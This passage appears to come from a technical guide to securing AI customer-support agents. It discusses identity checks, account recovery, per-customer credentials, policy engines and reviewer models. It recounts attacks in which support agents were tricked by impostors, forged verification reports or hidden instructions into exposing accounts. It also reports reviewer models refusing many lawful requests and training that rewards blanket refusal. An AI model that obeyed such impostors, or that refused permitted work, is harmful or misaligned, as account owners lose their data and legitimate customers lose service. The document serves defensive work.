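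For email, it is safest to treat the sender's address as unproven. The agent can answer general questions, but when someone asks about an account, it replies with an invitation to sign in. It should send that reply only to the address on the account, even if the message gives a different one, and should not copy in anyone else. This is less convenient for customers who prefer email, because they now have to log in to settle even a simple account question.

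On the telephone, a company can use the caller's number to find the account, but the number alone should not give access to it. If the company has an app that requires a login, it can ask the caller to approve the call there. For callers without the app, a one-time code is usually the practical choice.

Attempt limits matter more on the telephone than they may seem to. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire report taking over an account by guessing the last four digits of a social security number. Those digits have 10,000 possible values and never change, so each wrong guess rules one out. If a phone line allows three guesses per call and resets the count when the caller hangs up, an attacker can try half the values in 1,667 calls, which gives a 50% chance of finding the right one.

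A six-digit code that changes with every call is much harder to guess, because earlier failures don't help an attacker guess the next code. With a three-in-a-million chance per call, an attacker who makes 1,667 calls has only about a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Even so, the company should keep a single count of failures for each account across chat, phone and every other channel. Otherwise an attacker who reaches the limit in one channel can continue in another.

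A strict limit on verification attempts lets anyone lock a customer out by guessing wrongly on purpose. Increasing the delay before each new attempt is often better than blocking the account.

### Codes that the model never handles

Suppose that a customer of the retailer, already signed in, asks the agent to change the phone number on their account. The agent can help without ever deciding whether the customer has passed a check:

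1. The model calls a tool that requests verification for this change. The tool has no input for an email address or phone number.
2. Ordinary software finds the contact details already on the account and sends a random code there, in a message that says what the code will approve.
3. The customer enters the code in a separate box on the screen, so that it never becomes part of the conversation.
4. The software compares the code with the one it sent, counts any failure against the account, and discards the code after one use or a few minutes.
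5. The software records the result in a place that the tools can read and the model cannot change.
6. The tool that changes phone numbers reads this record and refuses to act without it.

The model only has to explain the process and tell the customer what happened. If it generated or compared the codes, an attacker could try to make it reveal the right code, accept a wrong one, or lose count of failed attempts. A short program can generate codes, compare them, and count failures reliably, so using a language model for these tasks adds risk and no benefit.

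The tool in the first step accepts no destination for the code, which would have prevented the Instagram attack. A model that can supply a destination may supply the one the attacker typed, but without that input, even a completely deceived model can only send the code to the real owner.

NIST's digital identity guidelines, revised in 2025, are written for federal agencies, but many companies follow them voluntarily. They require codes sent by text message or phone call to have at least six digits, expire within ten minutes and work only once. They also cap consecutive failed attempts at 100 per account, though a shop could reasonably set a much lower limit. They don't accept email as a second factor for ordinary logins, partly because a thief with the mailbox password can read any code sent there.

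Codes do not protect a customer who gives one away. An impostor can trigger a genuine code, phone the customer while pretending to be the retailer, and ask them to read it out. A message that names the action ("this code changes your phone number") gives the customer a chance to notice. Passkeys, which use a secret stored on the customer's device and work only with the company's real website, protect much better because there is no code to read out. Krebs on Security recommends them, along with physical security keys, as the strongest form of two-factor authentication. But customers need a compatible device, and those who lose it may have to go through account recovery.

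### Changing the details on file

Sending verification codes only to the contact details on file gives attackers a reason to change those details. Zenity's attack on Salesforce's Einstein assistant replaced customers' email addresses with the attacker's own. After such a change, even a check that works as designed would send its code to the attacker.

The retailer can reduce this risk by requiring the customer to enter two codes before it changes an email address. The code sent to the old address or phone shows that the owner wants the change, and the code sent to the new address shows that the address works and was typed correctly. Meta's assistant required only the code sent to the new address.

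The retailer should also notify the old address and accept cancellations of the change from it for perhaps a week. Until then, the new address can receive order updates but cannot be used to reset the password. An honest customer will barely notice the restriction unless they forget their password that week, while a thief can reset the password only if the owner overlooks the notice until the week is over.

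Location and device checks can still be useful as warnings. If a request comes from a new country, the software can ask for more proof of identity. But a familiar location should not by itself reduce the proof required, because the Instagram attackers imitated one.

### Recording the result of a check

After a customer passes a check, the company needs to keep the result in a form that no conversation can alter. Hu recommends carrying the status separately from the prose. For example, the verification software can write the status to a database record attached to the session, and the tools can read it from there.

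A single "verified" mark is too vague. Proving control of the phone number on an account could be enough to change a delivery slot but not a bank account. The retailer should therefore record which account the check covered, how the customer passed it, which action it permits, and when it expires. The permission should lapse if the customer ends the chat or asks about a different account.

The tools must check this record every time and ignore any report of a check that appears in the conversation. Forged reports caused most of the forbidden payments in Uchibeke's tests. An attacker can still get the model to treat a check as done, but the refund tool will find no entry in the separate record and reject the request.

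When a chat passes to another agent or a human, the record should go with it and appear beside the summary, in a part of the screen where customers' text cannot appear. Employees need this separation as much as models do. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a support system that displayed text quoted in a customer's email as if it were an earlier message from the company. In their example, the forged history included an approval for a $4,200 refund, which both the agent and any employee reading the thread could have taken for a colleague's decision.

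This design requires the company to connect its chat system to its login and verification software and keep them in sync, which takes far longer than adding a sentence to the agent's instructions. A small shop whose agent only answers questions about opening hours doesn't need it, but once the agent can read or change accounts, the added sentence is a poor substitute for this design.

### Keeping staff out of the customer chat

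The simplest defence against people who falsely claim to be administrators is to give the customer chat agent no administrator mode. Regional administrators at the retailer should instead sign in with a staff account and look up orders in a separate internal system. A real administrator who opens the customer chat then gets the same access as any other customer.

Establishing the customer's identity outside the conversation also makes it easier for the agent to refuse, because it no longer has to work out whether the person in the chat holds the job they claim. The same was true at Uchibeke's mock bank, where claiming a job title could not add a permitted recipient.

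Companies tend to weaken this separation for convenience. Developers may add a phrase that switches on a test mode, when they could instead test on a copy of the system filled with invented customers. Supervisors may want to step into a difficult chat and give the agent orders. They can intervene from their own screen, where the company's login system identifies them, and the software can pass their decision to the tools without adding it to the customer's conversation.

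If one agent serves both staff and customers, the session should determine from the start which tools the agent receives. Someone who signed in as a customer would need to leave the chat and sign in again as an employee to use staff tools. This is a small inconvenience for employees who also shop at the company, but it prevents an impostor from getting those tools by sounding like an employee in the chat.

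### When the owner has lost the usual proof

Everything described so far depends on the customer having some way to prove their identity. People who ask for account recovery have usually lost it. They may have forgotten their password, changed their phone number, and stopped using the email address they signed up with. An honest owner in this position looks very much like a thief, who also has no password and wants the company to accept a new address.

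Refusing everyone protects accounts from impostors but leaves owners who have lost access without help. The *Class Action Complaint* (2024) in a proposed suit against Meta, filed well before the takeovers, alleges that the company does nothing for users who lose their accounts to hackers, having cut its support staff in 2022 and 2023. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2024) describes another case, in which the owner of a hacked Instagram account complained to the Irish regulator in January 2024. The settlement record is dated more than eight months later, although paperwork may account for some of that time.

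Meta therefore had good reason to make recovery easier. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that the relative success rate for recovering hacked accounts rose by more than 30% in the US and Canada that year. That figure counts owners who regained access, but to judge whether a looser check is worthwhile, a company also has to count the impostors it lets in.

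Choosing how strict to make an identity check can be hard. In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 account recovery requests, 9,900 from owners and 100 from impostors. A lenient check accepts 95% of owners and 5% of impostors, so it locks out 495 owners and gives away five accounts. A strict check accepts 80% of owners and 1% of impostors, so it locks out 1,980 owners and gives away one account. Compared with the lenient check, the strict check prevents four thefts but locks out 1,485 more owners.

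On those numbers, many companies would choose the lenient check, but the share of impostors can rise if word spreads that the check is easy. News of the Instagram method spread through Telegram groups in much this way. If 10,000 impostors arrive, they would gain access to 500 accounts under the lenient check, compared with 100 under the strict one. A company should therefore be ready to tighten the check quickly when requests surge.

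NIST's guidelines recognize the first four methods in the table below. A waiting period is a common addition.

| Method | What the owner needs | Cost to the owner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | A code kept since sign-up | Storing it safely for years | Many people lose it |
| New code sent to a confirmed contact | Another address or phone on file | A short delay | Old phone numbers pass to strangers |
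| Recovery contact | A trusted person named beforehand | Setting it up and asking for help | The contact may be deceived, or no longer a friend |
| Repeated identity check | The documents used when the account was opened | Time, and loss of privacy | Does not work if the account never had a confirmed identity |
| Waiting period with notices | Nothing | Days without the account | Fails if the owner no longer sees the notices |

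For accounts that use two-factor authentication, the guidelines generally require more than one of these proofs. The owner can provide two recovery codes obtained by different methods, provide one code and a factor they still have, or repeat the identity check. The guidelines also require the service to notify the owner after a recovery. They do not allow security questions, such as the name of a first pet, because other people can often find or guess the answers.

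The identity check is the strongest option for a bank, which has known its customers' legal names from the start. It is much less useful to Instagram, where many accounts belong to a nickname, a business or a fictional character. A passport cannot connect someone to an account with no legal name on record. For accounts like these, a company has to rely on proofs that the owner set up earlier, so it should ask customers to add a second contact or save a recovery code while they can still sign in.

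Retailers can handle this more easily, because most of their customers don't need their old account. A customer who has lost every proof can open a new one, and the retailer can help with a current order by sending the parcel to the address already printed on it. If the retailer does restore an old account, it can do so in stages, so that a mistaken recovery exposes much less. The customer gets a working login at once, but saved cards and past addresses stay hidden until they provide further proof or the waiting period ends.

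The agent can still explain the options, find out which proofs the customer still has, and start the chosen process. It should not be able to choose where a code goes, shorten a waiting period, or switch off two-factor authentication because the customer says they have lost their phone. A lost phone is the most common honest reason for recovery, but it is also the obvious claim for the Instagram attackers to try next, since they could not get past a second factor.

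### Would a human do better?

Many victims of the Instagram takeovers wanted help from a person, but 404 Media reports that they had no way to reach one. Passing difficult cases to a person is still an imperfect safeguard, because attackers were deceiving human help desks long before companies replaced them with language models. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, considered chatbots just as eager to help as human staff and just as easy to trick.

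The best-documented recent example is the August 2023 attack on Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products. In a lawsuit filed in California in July 2025, Clorox alleged that the attacker phoned its IT help desk, run by the contractor Cognizant, and asked for password resets. Clorox said the staff granted them without checking who was calling, although it had given Cognizant a procedure for verifying callers. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant disputed the claim, arguing that Clorox had hired it for a narrow help-desk service and was responsible for its own security.

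If Clorox's account is right, the failure closely resembles the one at Instagram. In both cases, someone asked politely for access to another person's account, and nothing outside the conversation stopped the person or program handling the request from granting it. Clorox says it supplied a written procedure, but that procedure worked only if each employee followed it, much as the retailer's instructions work only if its agent follows them. Software that blocks a password reset until a separate check has succeeded would have protected both companies.

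The Instagram attackers got into far more accounts, an average of up to 460 a day between 17 April and 31 May. An attacker who had to persuade a human would need a phone call for every account, and some employees would become suspicious and warn their colleagues. Android Authority similarly points out that automation can repeat one mistake around the clock for anyone who discovers it. But the Clorox attacker needed very few resets to cause enormous damage, because those passwords belonged to employees with access to the company's internal systems.

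Neither case gives a failure rate for humans or models, so the two cases cannot show which is easier to deceive. A company that keeps human staff for recovery should give them the same limits as the agent, with no button that skips the check. It will need some exceptions, such as for a customer who lost their phone and documents in a house fire. Two employees can approve these together after calling back on a number already on file or seeing the customer in a shop. The company can accept that this will take days.

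## Limiting what the agent can read and change

Once the login session has identified the customer in the chat, the retailer's tools and database have to enforce the limits on what that customer may read and change.

### Assuming that the model has already failed

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) proposes judging an agent as if an attacker wrote everything its model produces. The design passes if the attacker still cannot go beyond the rights the agent was explicitly given. For the retailer, this means checking what a person could reach by typing tool calls directly, which in the original design was every customer's record.

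This test measures only the damage that follows a failure, so the result is the same whether the model rejects 95% or 99.9% of users who falsely claim to be administrators.

Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from the test. They intended them for systems in which several agents pass work to one another, but most of the requirements also suit a single support agent.

| Requirement | Meaning for the retailer |
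|---|---|
| Traceable authority | Every action leads back to the customer who signed in |
| Rights that only narrow | If the main agent passes work to a returns agent, the returns agent gets access to one order |
| Credentials tied to one program | A stolen credential does not work on the thief's computer |
| Short lifetimes | The agent's access ends soon after the chat does |
| Regular replacement of keys | A leaked key stops working before long |
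| Revocation that reaches everything | Cutting off a suspicious chat also cuts off any agent it passed work to |
| A tamper-evident log | Staff can find out which chat caused a change |
| Decisions made outside the model | Ordinary software approves or refuses each tool call |

The last requirement matters most. If the model decides who gets access, anyone who controls the model gets access too.

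The researchers built a small authorization program that meets these requirements and compared it with the common practice of giving every agent the same broad credential. They simulated 2,000 scenarios in a system with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with the broad credential, but only 1.5 on average with narrowed credentials. The size of that gap depends on how large they made the system, but the average for narrowed credentials would stay the same in a larger one because it depends only on the task.

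Dantuluri and Sundi sell a product in this field, and they ran their tests without a live model. This only slightly weakens their security claim, which already assumes the attacker can choose the model's output. But the tests don't show how often the limits would interfere with ordinary work. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

### Listing every tool and field

The retailer starts by listing each tool the agent can call, the inputs the model controls, the fields the tool returns and the changes it can make. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends such an inventory and advises companies to examine tools in combination. A tool that reads private data and a tool that sends messages can together leak data that neither could leak alone. The retailer also needs to keep the list current, because a software update may give a read-only connection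 the ability to change data.

Suppose the retailer's list includes a parcel tracker that accepts any order number and returns the recipient's name and address. Every customer has placed at least one order, so the tracker can be used to look up any of the 2,000,000 customers, although nobody had thought of it that way.

The list of fields often shows that the tools return more than the agent needs. In the telephone company test described earlier, a lookup needed only to find the account also gave the model a date of birth and payment methods. The retailer's agent needs only the delivery status and perhaps the town to answer a question about a late parcel. A field that never enters the model's input cannot leak through a reply, a summary or a stored transcript. OpenAI points out that requiring approval before the agent sends a message does not undo an earlier read of sensitive data.

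*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between choosing which tools an agent gets and deciding whether to allow each call. Both are needed, because an agent that properly has a refund tool can still use it to send money to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit). All three let developers choose the tools, but by default none checked the values in a call against a policy before running it. Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of these last three claims to be an authorization system, so a company that builds on them has to add the check itself.

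The check matters more if the company uses a cheap model to handle a high volume of chats. In a 27-model test that Mellafe Zuvic summarizes, twelve cheaper models attempted an unauthorized call in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. The attacks were instructions hidden in material the agent read, so the rates may differ for a customer who lies in the chat.

### Taking the customer number from the session

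The retailer removes the customer number input from the lookup tool. When the model calls the tool, the retailer's server adds the number from the login session.

A service account doesn't distinguish between the program making a call and the person it is calling for. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design that separates the two. A service token identifies the agent's software and cannot represent a user. The system attaches a verified user to the session, and every tool call must carry the identifier of that user's latest verified message. A tool can then refuse a call that comes from the right program but isn't tied to a verified user.

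A customer with several orders has to say which one they mean, so the parcel tracker can accept an order number from the model. It can then search for an order that has this number *and* belongs to the customer in the session. If it finds nothing, it should return the same message whether the order does not exist or belongs to someone else. Separate messages would let an attacker find out which guessed numbers are real.

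The same rule works for saved addresses and payment cards. The model can choose from those that belong to this customer but cannot add new ones.

The server must also repeat the check whenever the caller changes. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examines servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Some of these servers authorize access once and keep it open, so a later caller can act under permission that an earlier one obtained. The only pattern that prevented this tied permission to the caller's identity and checked it again for each new caller.

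### Replacing the service account

After these repairs, the service account can still read every record, so one forgotten check or a tool added later would bring back the original problem. The retailer therefore gives each chat its own short-lived credential, which covers one customer and the few actions a support chat needs.

Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack*, another DEF CON 34 poster, shows what can happen without this step. It describes a month of authorized attacks on two assistants that employees used through Slack, a workplace chat service. The assistants acted through service accounts that had too much access, when they should have used the permissions of the employee who was asking. In conversations with several participants, one employee could receive another's Gmail and Zoom data. An assistant also kept its access to GitHub, a code-hosting service, after the user had disconnected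 GitHub.

Per-person credentials would address the service accounts but would not by themselves fix the shared conversations. Once one person's data is in the model's input, no database permission can stop the model from repeating it to someone else. A support agent could face the same problem when a customer copies other people on an email thread. The retailer should start each customer's conversation with an empty input and reload only what that customer may see. The GitHub fault needs a third repair, a test that revoked access has ended.

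The database can also enforce the limits. Many databases offer row-level security, which attaches a rule to a table and applies it to every query. If the rule requires the customer number to match the current session, a query for all orders returns only this customer's orders, even if the tool's developer forgot to filter them. Column permissions can similarly block the chat's credential from reading fields such as dates of birth. This follows OpenAI's advice to put each limit as close as possible to what it protects.

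Row-level security can fail if it is set up carelessly. Programs often reuse database connections to save time, and if the server does not reset the customer number before each reuse, one customer's rows can appear in another's chat. Administrator accounts also commonly bypass the rules, so the agent must never connect through one. A retailer that rents its order system may be unable to add such rules, but it can put its own small program between the agent and that system and apply the filter there.

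### Changes that are hard to undo

An agent that can reach only one account can still seriously harm that account's owner. The retailer should sort the agent's tools by how easily it could reverse their effects. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue that how certain a system must be before it acts should depend mainly on how reversible the action is. A customer can move a delivery slot back, but a refund to a new bank account may be gone within minutes.

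For changes of the second kind, the software asks the customer for confirmation through a phone number or email address already on the account. The software should write that message itself, using the values in the waiting tool call. If the agent wrote it, an attacker could get the agent to describe a $20 refund while the call contained $2,000. The software should then run the call with exactly the values the customer approved, and ask again if any of them change.

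Fixed checks can reject many bad calls before anyone has to confirm them. Mellafe Zuvic's program, ScopeGate, applies them in order:

1. The tool must be on the approved list.
2. Values such as the destination account must be on a list that the operator wrote.
3. Any amount of money must be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where a repeat would do harm, the call must carry a key that prevents it from running twice.
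5. The program refuses anything that fails a check or causes an error.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal and adjusted. An earlier version had failed on NaN, the value computers use for an undefined number, because comparing it with the ceiling never produced the result "too high". Fixed software can therefore have gaps, but unlike a model's tendency to believe people, a gap like this stays closed once a developer corrects the comparison.

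*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that asking for confirmation too often causes prompt fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. It recommends asking only about actions above a certain level of risk, so the retailer would not send a code for a new delivery slot.

The rules will still block some reasonable requests, such as a refund for a damaged sofa that exceeds the ceiling. The agent can collect the details and pass them to an employee, who checks the real order and decides under their own login. OpenAI recommends telling staff which limit blocked the request and what evidence would justify an exception. Otherwise, the employee has only the refusal and the customer's persuasive account to go on.

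### The retailer's chat, reworked

The table shows how many customers' data one chat can expose if an attacker controls everything the model writes. The last column shows the number if one tool's own check also contains a mistake.

| Design | Customers exposed | With a mistake in one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Lookup takes the number from the session | 2,000,000, through the parcel tracker | 2,000,000 |
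| Parcel tracker also checks who owns the order | 1 | 2,000,000 |
| Database credential covers one customer | 1 | 1 |

The attacker can now repeat all six turns of the original conversation and may well deceive the model again. But the lookup tool has no input field for the stranger's number, so it returns the attacker's own record. If the attacker gives a stranger's order number to the parcel tracker, it returns a not-found error.

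Persistence no longer helps an attacker either, because opening more chats won't give them access to a stranger's record unless the software itself is faulty. Limiting the number of chats may still help against other kinds of abuse.

### What an attacker can still do

A thief with a stolen session receives the victim's record, because the session identifies the thief as the victim in every check. Dantuluri and Sundi's program behaved the same way when an attacker presented both a stolen credential and the matching identity. Each stolen session exposes one record. Hiding full card numbers and asking for fresh proof of identity before sensitive changes make that record less useful to the thief.

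A dishonest customer can also lie about their own order, for instance by reporting that a parcel never arrived. Authorization cannot detect this lie, because the order and the card that receives the refund both belong to the customer. Other software can check some of the claim against the courier's delivery record, and it can refuse to refund more than the customer paid.

Limits on single calls can miss fraud that builds up over many calls. If the retailer allows automatic refunds of up to $50, a customer with 20 small orders could collect $1,000 without breaking the rule. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and named limits on accumulated effects as one of the two main remaining gaps. The retailer can cap each customer's monthly refunds, but a group with many accounts could still get around the cap.

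Tool permissions also don't restrict what the agent writes in its replies. It could promise a discount that the company never offered, or invent a returns policy. It might also repeat something from a careless staff note, such as the name and phone number of the neighbour who complained about a delivery. The note is in the customer's own record, so the database will return it. Filters on replies may catch some of this, but it is safer not to give the agent access to internal notes.

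### Fixed rules or a second model

A policy engine keeps permission rules in one place, whereas checks written separately into dozens of tools soon become inconsistent. Cedar is a language for writing such rules, while OpenFGA works out permissions from stored relationships, such as who owns an order. The tool tells the engine which person, action and object a request involves, and the engine allows or refuses it. The engine always gives the same answer to the same request if the rules and facts haven't changed.

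An attacker's messages cannot directly affect a rule engine, because it does not read the conversation. But its decisions depend on the facts it receives. If the model fills in the customer's role and writes "administrator", a correct rule will give the wrong answer, so the facts have to come from the session and the database. Mellafe Zuvic goes further and excludes any rule that a language model helped to write, even in advance. Many companies now use models for most of their programming and would find this exclusion impractical, so careful human review of the rules may be a sensible compromise.

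Some companies instead use a second model to review the first model's proposed actions. The reviewer can take into account information that nobody has entered as structured data, such as an email in which a manager approves refunds for one week. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationPairs, a test of how well reviewers do this.

Each of its 50 scenarios has four versions, two lawful and two forbidden, that share the same action and differ only in the evidence of permission. For example, a refund might be lawful while a manager's approval stands and forbidden once the manager withdraws it. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses therefore gets exactly half of the versions right. Three security specialists labelled the 200 versions separately and agreed on 186 before discussing the rest. The researchers used 160 versions for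 the main test, and the table shows results for six of the eight reviewers.

| Reviewer | Lawful actions allowed, of 80 | Forbidden actions allowed, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 80 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 69 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65 | 6 |
| Nemotron | 76 | 58 |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 72 |

Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard made no mistakes in 160 cases. Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions because it checks for harmful content, and a refund contains none. The researchers included it as a comparison and did not expect it to check permissions. A company that relies on a content-safety filter to check authorization could let forbidden actions through for the same reason.

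The perfect scores are encouraging, but the test varied whether permission existed and did not expose the reviewer to a persistent attacker. If the reviewer reads the customer's messages, the story that misleads the agent can mislead the reviewer too.

Jing and colleagues also gave three reviewers 1,215 requests from public Cedar and OpenFGA examples and treated the engines' answers as correct. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of the 448 forbidden requests and refused ten of the 767 permitted ones. The wrong approval let a man view a whole folder because he owned one document in it. GPT-OSS Safeguard, which made no errors in the first test, refused 174 permitted requests, including a woman's request to see an expense claim she had submitted. Because the engines supplied the correct answers, the test could not show a model outperforming them. It measures how closely models reproduce written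 rules, but not whether those rules match what a company wants.

Adding a second reviewer can make matters worse. When GPT-OSS Safeguard checked everything that Qwen3.5-27B had approved, it removed the single wrong approval but also vetoed 171 lawful requests. In real customer service, forbidden requests are probably much rarer than in these examples. If they make up one in 1,000 and the error rates stay the same, the extra reviewer would prevent about two wrong approvals per million requests and refuse roughly 223,000 lawful requests. Putting a strong reviewer after a weak one worked far better. Qwen3.5-27B removed 260 of the 261 wrong approvals by the smaller Qwen3.5-9B and wrongly vetoed only eight lawful requests.

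A broken reviewer can also score well on blocked attacks. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B had to explain its decision in a set format, and no forbidden action went through. But the software could not read 125 of its 160 answers and blocked those actions by default, so only 10 of the 80 lawful actions succeeded. Forcing the output into the right format raised that number to 71, and still no forbidden action went through. However, the repaired version refused a $75 refund that was within an employee's approved limit of $100 and that a simpler prompt had allowed. Jing and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a set of lawful requests in advance and checking after every change that each one still works.

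For the retailer, a policy engine is better for deciding whose record a chat may open, because the rule is simple and the facts are already in the database. A reviewing model could help with vaguer questions, such as whether a complaint deserves a goodwill credit. It should only be able to refuse a request or send it to an employee, so that a customer who fools it still can't get anything the fixed rules forbid.

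### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Other designs change how the agent works so that an attacker's text has less influence on which tools it calls. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, introduced the best known of them, CaMeL. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a short program, and an interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. A separate model with no tools reads emails and other outside material, and can only supply values for the program to use.

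Each value carries a label that records where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. A hidden instruction in an email therefore cannot add a step to the program. If the email supplies a new payment address, the label shows where the address came from, and the policy can reject it.

However, CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and in the retailer's chat the attacker writes that request. The first model would produce a valid program to look up another customer. Only the policy at the tool call could stop it, and that policy would need the same session identity as the simpler tools described above. CaMeL adds more protection for an agent that reads incoming email or product reviews, where an honest customer may be the victim.

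Limiting what an agent can read and change can also make it much less useful. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against hidden instructions that an attacking model kept improving. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found a more extreme result on 60 tasks in shopping, programming and daily life. The table gives their figures for GPT-4o, an older model. Progent adjusts the agent's access to tools as it works, while DRIFT starts from a plan and uses a model to judge departures from it.

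| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks because it fixes its program before seeing any results, and every task in this test required a change of plan. In an older, widely used test, only 6 of 97 tasks did. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user anything. A support agent can ask questions, and could write a new program after each answer. A retailer's agent would therefore probably fail fewer tasks than the table suggests, especially when handling routine questions about parcels.

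*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a furniture retailer's chatbot, whose users might try to return other people's orders. The paper recommends blocking access to other users' data for the whole session, and it also suggests two simpler patterns. In the first, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions, and the result goes straight to the customer without passing through the model again. Hidden text in the results therefore can't influence the model, but the agent will refuse any reasonable request that the developers did not foresee.

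In the second pattern, the system turns the customer's message into a database query and then deletes the message before the model writes its reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a buyer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. Deleting the message at every turn would remove the accumulated conversation that an attacker posing as an administrator depends on. The agent would also forget what honest customers had told it two messages earlier, which would frustrate many of them.

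Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), adapted from Willison's three conditions for data theft, is a quick check for dangerous designs. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of the following within one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, Meta calls for human approval or another reliable check. The retailer's agent has all three. In Meta's travel assistant example, the assistant asks a person to confirm each booking. An attacking customer would confirm their own request, so the retailer needs approval from the real account owner or an employee.

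Meta published the rule less than five months before it launched the support agent involved in the Instagram takeovers. The email comparison missing in that case is the sort of reliable check the rule requires. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the access it needs. In the retailer's case, least privilege provides most of the protection, because the only private data the agent can still reach belongs to the customer who is asking.

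### When strict limits strand honest customers

Bhatia and Neuman object that security researchers tend to count a blocked action as a success without asking what happened to the user. In their example, a personal assistant pays a deposit to hold a rental flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the transaction, but the user loses the deposit and the flat. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

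The same thing can happen at the retailer. A customer asks to swap a coat bought in a sale for a larger size. The agent cancels the order and tries to place a new one, but a rule blocks the sale price because the sale has ended. The customer is left without a coat even though every check worked. The retailer can prevent this by having the software check both steps before carrying out either, and restore the original order if the new one fails.

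Bhatia and Neuman want such a remedy to be attached to the permission, so that whichever agent meets the problem has instructions for undoing the damage. They also ask for a short summary telling the user which actions went through, which ones the system reversed and which ones it cannot reverse. They hypothesize that easy recovery could tempt developers to weaken the original checks. Their argument is conceptual and includes no count of stranded users, so it cannot show how often strict limits cause this kind of harm.

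Some honest customers need access to an account that isn't theirs. A daughter may manage her elderly father's orders, or a widower may need to return something his wife bought. The rule of one customer per session shuts both out, along with impostors. If the agent refuses such customers often enough, they will share passwords, which is less secure than a controlled exception. Jing and colleagues describe a similar danger inside companies, where staff who are repeatedly refused by mistake may turn off the safeguard or grant broader rights.

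The retailer can let account holders name a helper in advance and choose what the helper may do. The father signs in once and allows his daughter to track parcels and arrange returns, but not to see his cards or change his email address. A policy engine can store these permissions and apply them whenever she signs in to her own account. The agent can then reach both her records and, with fewer rights, her father's in one chat. Nobody can grant the widower permission, so his request goes to an employee, who can accept the return and refund the original card without opening the rest of the account.

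## What trained resistance, instructions and filters add

When the database limits each chat to one customer's records, an attacker gains much less by deceiving the agent. But if a company runs its agent on a service account that can access every record, protecting those records depends almost entirely on the model following its instructions. The model's developer can train it to follow instructions more reliably, the operator can write better ones, and separate software can check what enters and leaves the chat.

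### Training on conflicts that a script can grade

OpenAI now teaches the instruction hierarchy partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three ways this can go wrong. A model may break a rule because the rule was complicated, not because it obeyed the wrong person. The second model, which grades the answers, may grade them badly. A model can also earn a high reward by refusing everything.

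*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set that avoids these problems. Each task contains a simple rule from a high-ranking role, such as never revealing a certain PIN, and an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. An attacking model drafts that message, tries it on the model in training, and revises it based on whether it worked, until its attempts run out. A short program then checks whether the answer followed the rule. The attacks get harder as training goes on because the attacker always tests them against the latest version of the model.

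Some tasks include a permitted request that looks forbidden, such as a request for a password that the rule describes as not confidential. Refusing such a request counts as a failure.

OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Developer's rule kept against the user | 83% | 95% |
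| System's rule kept against the developer | 86% | 86% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Win rate in chat against the older model o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The second row is the closest to customer service, because a retailer's policy goes under the developer role. It uses multi-turn conversations in which people attacked earlier OpenAI models. They had adjusted their attacks to those models, so 95% probably overstates the new model's resistance.

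The human attackers in the fourth row targeted the model itself. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people, let them refine their attacks, and offered a bounty, usually $510, for successful attackers to share. The attackers did much worse against the trained model than against the original, even though they made more attempts per task (an average of 52, compared with 33).

The last two rows show a modest drop in ordinary usefulness, which could easily have been larger. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalize needless refusals, helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 77% to 61%. Average resistance rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, so a developer who looked only at blocked attacks would have chosen the worse model.

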